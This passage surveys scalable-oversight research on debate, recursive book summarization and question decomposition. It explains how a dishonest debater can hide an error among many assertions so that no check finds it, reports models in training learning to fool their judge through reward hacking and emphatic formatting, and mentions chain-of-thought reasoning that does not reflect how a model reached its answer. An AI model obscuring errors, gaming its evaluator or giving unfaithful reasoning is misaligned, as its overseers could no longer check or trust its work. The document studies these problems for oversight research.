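A dishonest debater can make a flawed argument without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that starts from any answer, true or false. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. The debater defends each of these two claims in the same way.

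In formal logic, suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. They choose a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both A and "A implies F". If A is true, the implication is false. If A is false, the implication counts as true because its premise fails. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The debater can then split both assertions in the same way, using a new claim for each, to get four assertions, of which exactly one is again false. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 assertions, each with less than a 1% chance of being the false one. The debater doesn't know which one is false, so cross-examining them cannot reveal it.

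The physics examples are less conclusive than the logical argument, because Barnes and Christiano built them within their own project and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. One commenter suggested that the honest side could debate whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may recognize a messy approach only because they have solved many similar problems, and may be unable to justify that impression to a layperson.

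This limitation affects honest experts too. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more claims than they can support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument whose every step a layperson can verify. Some expert knowledge comes from patterns in data, and the expert may never have reasoned through the steps that an argument tree requires.

### The same problem without debaters

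In iterated amplification, H can divide a question badly even though no opponent is building misleading arguments. A comment on *Debate update* describes the equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a decomposition that includes questions the model cannot answer. It is not always possible to tell such a decomposition from a good one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

Factored evaluation is more vulnerable, since the work under review may come from a model that was rewarded in training for convincing judges. Suppose a transit plan rests on a forecast with 100 steps, a different helper judges each step, and every helper reports that their step looks 99% credible. As the three cases above show, the person at the top cannot tell from these reports whether to accept the forecast. More careful checking helps only if the helpers can determine whether their steps are correct, and the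 model could have divided the forecast into steps that they cannot judge.

Obfuscation would also defeat Ought's Most Interesting Branch variant, because the honest expert could not tell which branch to explore. The arguments in the film-review study were too short for this problem to arise.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checks would be likely to expose an error in it. Random checks can do this if the argument is short, or if its conclusion would survive a few errors. For instance, suppose a conclusion is based on 100 pieces of evidence and is false only when at least 30 of them are wrong. If the conclusion is false, ten random checks will find a wrong piece about 97% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

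### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 result that debate can reach PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can win.

Their solution is to give up recursion and require the debaters to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, so an opponent can search the finished text for errors. In the programming example, the author would have to document in advance how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection.

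This prevents a debater from hiding an error in parts of the argument that nobody has written yet, but the complete argument may be too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, points out that a model may reach a conclusion in relatively few steps that another model could follow, while the version a person could follow is too long for the model to produce. If the length of the human version grew as the cube of the model's, for example, 1,000 steps would become a billion. Exploring only part of the argument tree was supposed to make such long arguments manageable.

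### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to recursion in 2025 with a protocol in which the honest side does not have to locate the error. A prover divides the problem into parts, and an estimator only assigns a probability that each part is true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states a probability for that answer. The more they agree, the more the prover earns at this stage.
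2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the main claim is too high or too low, and then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Only now does the estimator state probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. A random draw from these new probabilities determines which subclaims count as true, and therefore whether the main claim does. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if the result differs in the other direction.
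4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim as the main claim.
5. At the lowest level, human judgment takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

The game between the prover and the estimator is zero-sum. In the 100-step example, the estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. These probabilities are consistent with its view that the conclusion is false. The prover has to find a step for which 99% is the wrong probability of being true. If it bets on a random step being true, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, for an average gain of zero. The estimator therefore wins the debate without finding the error.

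The example leaves out the guarantee's requirement that the number of subclaims per division, q, stay small. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor q × 2³ᑫ, which is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. An argument with 100 steps would have to be divided over several levels, with only a few subclaims per division.

The theorem guarantees a minimum average reward, however the estimator plays, to a prover that answers truthfully and can divide the question into subclaims it knows how to answer. For every prover, there is also an estimator, with not too much more computing power, that limits the prover's average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly. An earlier preprint defined one of the main theorem's conditions wrongly, and the July 2026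 version of the paper corrects this error.

That condition is called stability. A division is ρ-stable if the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the claim that most studies favour the drug is stable with ρ = 4. In the 100-step argument, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 100.

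The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels below the original question. With three levels and ρ = 4, it is 1/256. With ρ = 10, it is 1/10,000, and training would need many more debates to detect it. If the only available divisions are unstable, the protocol rejects the prover's argument even when it is true. Its designers accept this because it makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. They suggest that models could write mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

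The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it does not show that ordinary training can find one. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Nobody has those answers for the questions that matter, so the construction cannot be used as a training method.

### Tests with people and models as judges

Most experiments on debate have tested whether arguments help a judge, without dividing the question further. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people written arguments for a right and a wrong answer about a long text they had not read in full, and found no improvement in accuracy. Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and obtained more encouraging results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in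 accuracy from training the debaters, after earlier attempts had found no significant increase. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much. They provide little evidence about deep trees, since a judge who lacks only the text can benefit from a well-chosen quotation.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes later experiments at Google DeepMind that also concern whole answers. One model solves a competition mathematics problem, another criticizes the solution, and a third judges whether it is correct. The judge's verdict serves as the reward, and the researchers use the known answers only to measure accuracy. When they trained the solver without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, because the solver learned to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy levelled off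 at a higher value, which closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

The critic learned to fool the judge too, using bold type and capital letters and insisting that the solution contained an irrefutable flaw. The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's visible output because accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit. The experiment is good evidence that an opponent can improve a training signal, but it does not test whether recursion would help, because nobody divided the disputed solution into subclaims.

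*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, updated June 2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. On code, logic and mathematics, debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability. If a similar threshold applied in a deep tree, it would limit how weak the judge at the bottom could be, however far the debaters had narrowed the dispute.

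*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) is the closest test of decomposition. Guan and Hou tried to train a prover and an estimator on questions about long texts, but neither learned much. The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter model, the prover's first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it had the text.

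Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training, and say that scale alone does not explain it. Their experiments cannot support such a general conclusion, because the trees were shallow and the models had between one and eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. They also trained the estimator directly on labels from a stronger model, which the protocol does not provide for. The results show that small models may fail to produce coherent subclaims even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Guan and Hou included no arguments with deliberately hidden errors, so they did not test the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

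## Recursive summarization of whole books

The small models in Guan and Hou's experiments could not find useful subclaims, and Ought's participants often struggled to find useful subquestions. Summarizing a novel avoids this difficulty, because a program can cut the text into consecutive pieces. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided books this way and used human feedback to train a model on a task that takes a person many hours to judge. They worked on OpenAI's alignment team, which Christiano and Jan Leike managed. OpenAI announced the paper in *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), calling the project "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques".

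The models were versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). The training books, mostly fiction, averaged over 100,000 words.

### A tree of passages and summaries

A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, if possible at chapter breaks or blank lines, and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text, which the model summarizes in turn, and so on until one summary remains. A typical tree has four levels:

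| Level | What the model summarizes | Longest summary | Tasks per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens | About 3 |
| 3 (top) | The summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to follow on its own, so the model also receives summaries of earlier parts from the same depth in the tree, as many as fit in its context window. Wu and colleagues call these the previous context. For example, when the model summarizes pages 5 and 6, it reads those two pages and the end of its summaries of pages 1 to 4. These summaries cover roughly what has happened so far, but nothing that comes later. Early tests showed that the previous context helped. Supplying the preceding pages themselves worked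 less well, since so few fit in the window.

Every task in the tree is to shorten a text by a factor of five to ten, so one model can do them all. The team first tried separate models for the two lowest levels, but a single model for both did better.

### Feedback on one task at a time

The people who supplied the training signal, whom OpenAI calls labelers, did not have to read the books. For a task above the lowest level, the best model available first wrote all the summaries below it, and the labeler saw only those. Training then went through four steps, which the team repeated many times:

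1. Labelers write summaries, called demonstrations, and the model trains to imitate them.
2. The model writes two summaries of the same text, and a labeler picks the better one.
3. A reward model trains on these comparisons.
4. The summarizing model trains by reinforcement learning to earn a high score from the reward model. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the version that learned from demonstrations.

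At the lowest level, a labeler needed about two and a half minutes to read the passage, four to write a summary as a demonstration, and one and a half to compare two summaries. Labelers usually made three comparisons per passage, so each comparison was more than three times as fast to collect as a demonstration. Once the model had seen enough demonstrations, it also learned more from comparisons than from further demonstrations. In a test with the smaller model on the opening passages of books, 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons gave clearly better summaries than 20,000 demonstrations. With half as much data of each kind, adding comparisons had no such advantage. These results support Ought's decision to study judging instead of producing, at least for short texts that a labeler can read in full.

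Labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book, and over an hour more to write a summary. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate that a label for a whole book takes over 50 times as long as a label for one task in the tree. In the time needed for 100,000 labels in the tree, labelers could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books.

The estimate assumes that each reader contributes one summary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could write several, although their labelers found it hard to make them distinct. If someone who has read a book instead rates 18 summaries of it, the reading time comes to 40 minutes per rating, while a comparison in the tree took about four minutes in total. The time saving would then be closer to a factor of ten. Even so, whole-book labels would have been hard to use in 2021, because no model available to the team could process a whole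 book.

### Training inputs that shift as the lower levels change

Above the lowest level, the model summarizes its own earlier summaries. When training changes how the model summarizes passages, it also changes the model's inputs at the next level, so these are never quite like the ones it trained on. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. They expected it to be worst near the top of the tree and towards the end of a book, where each input depends on the largest number of earlier outputs. A similar shift affected H′ in the algorithmic puzzles.

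The team trained from the bottom up. Labelers started with only the first leaves, the 10 to 13 opening passages of each book. Once those summaries looked reasonable, the team added the level-1 task that combines them, completing what the paper calls the first subtree. In the last phase, the team trained on tasks from the full tree. They decided informally when to move on and did not measure the shift systematically, but they found that more training on passages generally led to better ratings one level up.

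### Forty books from 2020

To test the model, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books published in 2020 according to Goodreads. GPT-3 had not seen these books in training, which was important because the model drew on its memory of books it had seen. When the team replaced many of the names in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, the model still turned "you-know-who" into "Voldemort".

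Two labelers read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated each other's summaries and those of several models on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% received a 5. Most scored lower, and the model's average was well below the human average.

Although labelers could train the model without knowing the books, this evaluation was not broken into smaller tasks, so OpenAI still had to pay people to read whole books to find out how good the model's summaries were. At 12 hours per book, 80 readings take nearly 1,000 hours.

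The model also set a record on BookSum, a collection of well-known books with summaries from study-guide websites. The standard measure, ROUGE, counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. On single words, the best version scored 43.2, compared with 39.5 for the strongest earlier system. A program that could look at the reference summary while choosing sentences from the book scored 46.6. The final summaries were much shorter than the references, so the team instead joined the summaries from just below the top of the tree here. They could not rule out that GPT-3 had seen the BookSum texts in training.

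A question-answering test shows how much such memory can matter. Wu and colleagues gave their summaries to a separate model, which answered questions about books and films in the NarrativeQA collection. The results were competitive with earlier systems but below the best of them, and OpenAI later amended its original claim about the results. GPT-3, given neither the summaries nor the original text, set a record on three of the four measures and came very close on the fourth. It had evidently memorized many of the books, so the test is weak evidence of how well a model can read a new one.

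### Little gain from the upper levels

Models trained only on the first subtree did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. On BookSum's single-word measure, the first-subtree model scored 43.2 and the full-tree model scored 41.5.

Encouragingly, feedback on the opening pages of books, plus one step of combining summaries, was enough for the model to work through trees of about 200 passages. But this generalization was easier because every task in these trees has the same form, as in the algorithmic puzzles.

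It is less clear why feedback on the upper levels added nothing, though Wu and colleagues suggest several causes. They had tuned the large model very little because of the cost. Labelers agreed less often when working from incoherent summaries, so feedback on higher levels was noisier. During reinforcement learning on the full tree, only about a third of the tasks were passages from the book, compared with nearly nine tenths in a real tree. None of these causes explains well why the last model was worse at every level, and the team could not rule out a bug or bad luck. The result is therefore weak evidence against training on higher levels in general.

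Errors in the lower-level summaries carried over into the final ones. Raters scored whole-book summaries much lower than summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to mistakes accumulating across steps. These mistakes do less damage than in the error calculation for a proof, because one wrong detail does not make a whole summary worthless.

### A dance in *Pride and Prejudice*

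In one passage of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and its earlier summaries, and wrote that someone had asked for "her hand in marriage".

A mistake like this is hard to correct higher in the tree because OpenAI told labelers to consider only the text in front of them, whether a passage from the book or a set of summaries. If a summary reports a marriage proposal, the labeler one level up has to treat the proposal as a fact, and a summary that repeats it counts as accurate. Unlike the lookups in the algorithmic puzzles, the lowest summaries in a book tree can be wrong.

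Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let the labeler or the model consult the original text when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. The lower-level summaries would then have aided reading the book instead of replacing it. They decided against this because the model's context window was short and the change would have required more engineering and made the labelers' work harder.

The mistake about the marriage proposal was avoidable even with the passage alone. The guidelines asked labelers to mark uncertainty in square brackets, such as "[maybe]", and if the summary had kept the ambiguity, it could have been resolved at a higher level. Other losses are harder to prevent. Wu and colleagues imagine a book in which love or resentment builds up through small details, each too minor for its chapter's summary. Every summary could then be faultless and still leave out the book's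 main theme. In a mystery, a detail in chapter two may become important only in the last chapter. Reinforcement learning could not correct these losses because each task was rewarded separately, so the quality of the final summary did not affect the rewards for summaries lower in the tree.

Labelers most often complained that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong person. It also missed important points, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model had trouble with flashbacks and changes of scene, and many summaries read like lists of events. It did better on nonfiction. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, but four of them ranked first, second, fourth and fifth by average rating.

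### The missing parts of iterated amplification

Wu and colleagues describe their method as both a case of iterated amplification and a form of recursive reward modelling. The second description fits better, because the lower-level summaries mainly helped labelers give feedback, and the model learned from a reward. The method left out two parts of the original proposal.

The first was the choice of subquestions. A fixed program divided every book in the same way, and neither a person nor the model asked any questions. The experiment therefore could not test whether people or models can find useful divisions.

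A side experiment suggests what better subquestions might add. The team ran the tree on questions from NarrativeQA and included the question in every task. The model had to answer it from the passage or, if it couldn't, summarize anything relevant. The researchers judged that 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the results, compared with 10 of 100 from ordinary summaries. The sample was small and the researchers did the judging themselves, but the gain is plausible because a summary written for a specific question can keep details that a general summary would drop. However, this method requires a complete run of the tree for every new question.

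The second missing part was distillation. OpenAI never trained a single model to go directly from a book to its summary, because this would have required a far larger context window. Wu and colleagues add that it would have saved little computation, because most of the computation goes into the lowest level. Without distillation, the model could not take on larger tasks from one round to the next, so after any number of rounds it still read the book about 600 tokens at a time.

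Dividing the task made the summaries easier to inspect. A reader who doubted a statement in the final summary could trace it down the tree of summaries to its source passage and find the level at which any mistake had entered.

### Merging many summaries or updating one

Later language models could summarize reasonably well without special training, so researchers kept the tree but dropped the human feedback at each node. They used the method to summarize texts too long for the model's context window. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) calls this version hierarchical merging and compares it with incremental updating, in which the model reads the pieces in order and revises one running summary. Updating gives the model some information about everything that came before, but each step involves choosing what to add, what to drop and whether to rearrange the whole summary.

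Chang and colleagues used 100 recently published books, averaging 190,000 tokens, because models had memorized many of the books in BookSum. Four annotators read summaries by GPT-4 and marked every passage that confused them, such as the sudden appearance of an unexplained "mysterious man". They marked 353 errors in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. The researchers then had GPT-4 look for the same kinds of error in summaries by other models. The scores below give the percentage of sentences without an error.

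| Model | Tokens per piece | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

An average book requires about 93 rounds of updating when split into pieces of 2,048 tokens, but only three when the pieces are 88,000 tokens long. At that length, the disadvantage of updating disappears. Merging did not benefit from longer pieces.

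Neither the annotators nor GPT-4 saw the books, so the scores measure coherence but not accuracy. A summary can score well while describing events that are not in the book. The scores also did not closely match the annotators' preferences. When the annotators compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries, they found the updated one more detailed in 83% of cases and preferred the merged one overall by only 54% to 44%.

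Merging remains in use. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a test of book summaries, includes both methods, with pieces of about 2,048 tokens. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) found that repeated merging can amplify false statements. They reintroduced text from the source, either to replace the intermediate summaries or as evidence for correcting them. With Llama 3.1 models, this outperformed both plain merging and summarizing without merging. The approach is close to what Wu and colleagues had wanted to try, although here the model, rather than a human judge, consulted the source.

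### Reading a whole book at once

By 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 had context windows of a million tokens, enough to fit *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has nearly half a million words and takes up about 600,000 tokens. Developers no longer have to divide a novel before a model can read it, but the model may not make good use of the whole text.

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries written from a book's full text with summaries written from memory. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each of 25 classics five times from the full text and five times given only the title and author. The same two models then judged which summary in each pair was more complete. On average, the full-text summaries won for both models, but for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo* the summaries from memory often won. Fu and colleagues suspect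 that the models lose track of material in the middle of very long texts. The judges were models and assessed only completeness, so the scores do not measure which summaries contained more false statements.

Models that read long passages at once also tend to emphasize the end. When Claude 2 summarized a family saga in pieces of 88,000 tokens, it left out the entire first generation. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared human and model summaries of 150 novels and found the same emphasis on endings in the models' summaries. The 2021 model had favored earlier material, so long contexts may have replaced one bias with another.

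Dividing the text can therefore still help a model that could read all of it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, express the share of the ideal score that a divided system retains as a product:

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

The first factor is the share of the ideal score that the best possible combiner could reach given perfect work on every piece. It is low when the task depends on connections that the separate pieces cannot convey, such as resentment that builds up through details too small to mention. The second factor measures how well the actual combiner uses perfect pieces, and the third reflects how much the workers' mistakes lower the score. If each factor is 0.9, the system reaches 73% of the ideal score.

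The instructions to the workers matter too. If the task is to find the second smallest number in a long list, each worker has to return the two smallest numbers in its piece, because the two smallest numbers in the whole list may be in the same piece. If each worker returned only the second smallest number in its piece, the right answer could be lost.

Xu and colleagues compared reading 128,000-token texts whole with reading them in pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Dividing the texts improved summaries, answers to questions and searches for numbers. It failed at inferring which character was speaking in a dialogue, because the clues were spread across the text. They explain the successes by assuming that a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, while a divided system's loss grows only linearly. Under these assumptions, division must give a lower loss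 on sufficiently long texts.

This argument leaves open how long a text must be before dividing it gives a lower loss. Suppose the single model's loss is aT² for a text of length T, and the divided system's is bT. The two are equal at T = b/a. If a newer model reduces a to a hundredth of its value, this crossing point becomes a hundred times longer, perhaps longer than any novel. The experiments used models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so their crossing points probably do not hold for current models.

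Later comparisons mostly concern questions about a text, and they point in different directions:

- In *ChunkRank* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered simple questions about equally well from pieces and from whole documents. On questions that require several facts together, it was right 55% of the time with the whole document and 35% with pieces. Those documents averaged only about 1,300 tokens, so the result says little about novels.
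- *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) reports that a system that selects relevant passages matched full reading on articles of 5,000 to 7,000 tokens. On whole novels, it answered 56% of questions correctly. GPT-4 had reached 72% with the full text in an earlier test, but on a different set of novels, so the comparison is only suggestive.
- Kim and Kim (2025), in *NexusSum*, report record results on books, films and television scripts with a chain of models that first rewrites dialogue as description and then summarizes in pieces. Their measure was similarity to reference summaries.

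Models can now also decide for themselves how to divide a text, which the 2021 system could not do. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text outside the model's context and let the model write programs that search it, split it and call the model again on the pieces. The method handled inputs more than ten times as long as the context window, and it clearly outperformed ordinary use of the same models on shorter texts that fit in the window. With GPT-5, it had a median advantage of 26% over a method that repeatedly condenses the text. Zhang and colleagues did not use the division to help a person supervise the model, so their results support decomposition as a way to get better answers but not yet as a method of oversight.

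Most books now fit in a model's context window, so the model no longer has to read them in parts. Dividing a book is still useful when it makes the answer better or cheaper. None of these studies shows whether whole-book or divided reading produces better summaries of novels today, because none had human readers compare both kinds of summary for the same new books, written by a leading 2026 model.

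### Judging a summary of a whole book

A larger context window doesn't shorten the 12 hours a person needs to read a novel. Projects that rely on human feedback therefore still need to divide the judging, and this need was the reason for the 2021 project.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, so they did not have to pay for the reading. GPT-4 split each summary into separate claims, about 20 or more, and the readers judged every claim with the book at hand. A reader took about 11 hours to judge five summaries of one book, and the total cost was $5,200 for 26 books, or $40 per summary. In Claude 3 Opus's summaries, 91% of the claims were faithful to the book. Claude read up to 180,000 tokens at a time, enough for most of these novels. The figure was 78% both for GPT-4, which merged summaries of 2,048-token pieces, and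 for GPT-4 Turbo, which used 100,000-token pieces. Both the model and the length of the pieces varied, so it is unclear which of the two made Claude's summaries more faithful.

This method divides the summary into claims but does not divide the book. Each labeler in the 2021 tree knew only a fragment of the evidence, while each reader here knew all of it and often needed to. Half of the false claims that Kim and colleagues analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, and one reader remarked that the accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book. Checking individual claims also cannot reveal events that the summary omits, which the readers reported in their general comments instead.

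Kim and colleagues then tried to replace the readers with models on seven of the books. Claude 3 Opus did best when given the whole book and one claim, but it still did not spot false claims reliably. It scored 58 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of false claims a judge catches with the share of its flagged claims that are in fact false. Models did worse when given only the quotations that human readers had picked as evidence than when given the whole book or passages found by a search program. Ought's film-review judges had the same difficulty with short quotations.

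Training has improved such judges. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tests models on pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false, written by readers of 67 recent novels. The model gets the full book and has to judge each claim separately. *CLIPPER* (2025) makes training data for this task. A model first condenses a book into chapter outlines and a summary, then uses them to write claims with explanations. Other models then learn to judge these claims from the full text. The best of them improved from 28% to 76% on the project's own test set. This comes close to the distillation that was missing in 2021, because a model learns from work on a divided book to handle the whole book in one step. But the model learns to check claims instead of writing summaries, and its training relies on another model's outlines instead of human judgment.

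Dividing the judging can help even when a model can read the whole book. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well models detect false statements in summaries of novels, pairs each block of a summary with the matching part of the book, which uses far fewer tokens than checking against the full text. GPT-5.2 was most accurate with blocks of intermediate size and made more errors with larger ones because they contained many separate claims. DeepSeek-V3 kept improving up to the largest block size tested. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) examines ways to divide the work of judging a story's quality rather than a summary's truth. A model can average its scores for the chapters, revise its opinion after each chapter, or judge a condensed version of the book. The last method has the same problem seen with *Pride and Prejudice*, because a judge that sees only the condensed version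 cannot tell whether it is accurate.

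## Language models prompted to divide questions

A program can cut a novel into consecutive passages, but dividing most questions requires working out what the parts are. Since 2019, researchers have asked language models to do this, or have given them a ready-made division to follow. The experiments below divide the question while the model is answering and don't train a model on the combined answer, so they test amplification without distillation.

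### Early systems built on GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2019, while people still played every part in its music-review game, Ought also trained GPT-2 on human examples of dividing questions. One system worked on Complex Web Questions, a collection of questions that require combining several facts, such as where the river that rises in Shannon Pot ends. The system wrote subquestions, looked each one up on Google and combined the results, answering about 30% of the questions correctly.

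Ought also collected estimation questions, such as how many cells there are in an adult frog of a tiny species. The human solution divides the volume of the frog by the volume of one of its cells. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones in 15% of cases. This measure is strict because it doesn't count other valid solutions, such as dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a cell. GPT-2 could learn from the examples only when they had a rigid format, with a formal restatement of the question, the quantities to find and the formula that combines them. Ought called both results weak initial evidence that such training might be promising.

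EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, tested GPT-3 on arithmetic by putting worked examples in the prompt instead of training it. In the first task, GPT-3 simplified a nested expression such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 from the inside out, writing down each step. The second task, which was closer to factored cognition, defined a function h using two calls to a function g, and g using two calls to a function f. One call to GPT-3 listed the values needed, further calls found them, and another combined them. The number of calls therefore grew exponentially with the depth of the problem.

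| Depth | Nested, with steps | Nested, direct | Branched, divided | Branched, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 22% | 3% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 0.9% | 0% |

Dividing the problem helped at every depth, but accuracy fell quickly as errors accumulated. EleutherAI padded the direct prompts with spaces to the same length to check whether longer text alone explained the gain on nested expressions, and GPT-3 did slightly worse. The branched results may understate what GPT-3 could do, because the published sample prompts contain mistakes. For g(x) = 2f(x + 1) + 5f(x − 3), one example lists f(3) and f(7) as the values needed for g(5), instead of f(6) and f(2). Another gives 35 + 38 as 76 instead of 73.

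The gains disappeared on MathQA, a set of five-choice word problems. GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22% with or without worked solutions, close to the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI pointed out that no single procedure solves all of these problems and that the worked solutions skip large conceptual steps. GPT-3 thus benefited from dividing problems into steps when the task had a fixed rule, as in the 2018 puzzles, but failed when it had to find the steps itself.

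Stronger models soon made prompts of this kind common. In least-to-most prompting, by Zhou and colleagues, a model lists simpler subquestions and then answers them in order, with the earlier answers included in the prompt. However, Press and colleagues (2022) found that when a model answered all the subquestions correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time.

### Recipes that people debug

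Ought returned to language models with Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about academic papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought's developers improved Elicit's answers. They started with a simple program that picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and had a version of GPT-3 answer from it. They ran the program on papers for which they knew the right answers, inspected a record of every model call to see which step had failed, and divided or rewrote that step.

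The first two tasks concerned clinical trials. The third applied the best method from the second to papers about language processing, without redesigning it.

| Question | First program | Final program |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups of participants did each trial compare? | 55% | 86% |
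| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The test sets were small, with between 20 and 135 answers each, but most of the gains are too large to be due to chance. It is less clear how much of the gains came from dividing the questions. For the placebo question, the developers wrote a program that imitated how they read a trial themselves. It listed the groups of participants, described each one and asked whether any had received a placebo. It also asked a simpler question about each paragraph and combined the replies. The program's records showed that almost all the improvement came from the paragraph questions. A keyword search for terms such as "placebo" and "open-label" did nearly as well, at 94%, although it described the placebo correctly in only 10% of cases.

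On the language-processing papers, selecting paragraphs better raised accuracy from 38% to 55%. The rest of the gain came from adding worked examples to the prompt, which showed the model what kind of answer people wanted. Reppert and colleagues say their divisions mostly helped the model use a long text better. Current models can read a whole paper at once, so a similar program would probably help less today.

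The project was meant to make process supervision practical, and its records let a person trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it. But the developers always had the right answers, so they knew which records to inspect. Reppert and colleagues also expected that, without better tools, training on outcomes would eventually "crush process supervision performance-wise".

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

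By 2023, developers often had models write out their reasoning before answering, a method called chain of thought. The written reasoning is useful for oversight only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model may write a plausible justification for an answer it reached another way.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a team mostly at Anthropic, tested whether dividing questions would help. A sample question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. They compared three ways of answering it:

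- With chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one text and then chooses an answer.
- With chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers, such as when each band formed, but still in one text. It can see the original question throughout.
- With factored decomposition, a separate call answers each subquestion without seeing the original question. The model can use the replies to rewrite the remaining subquestions. A final call receives the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and chooses.

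The model was related to Claude 1.3. The prompts for all three methods contained examples based on the same 14 questions. The test had 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections. Two collections had questions that require several steps, one covered elementary science, and one covered common misconceptions.

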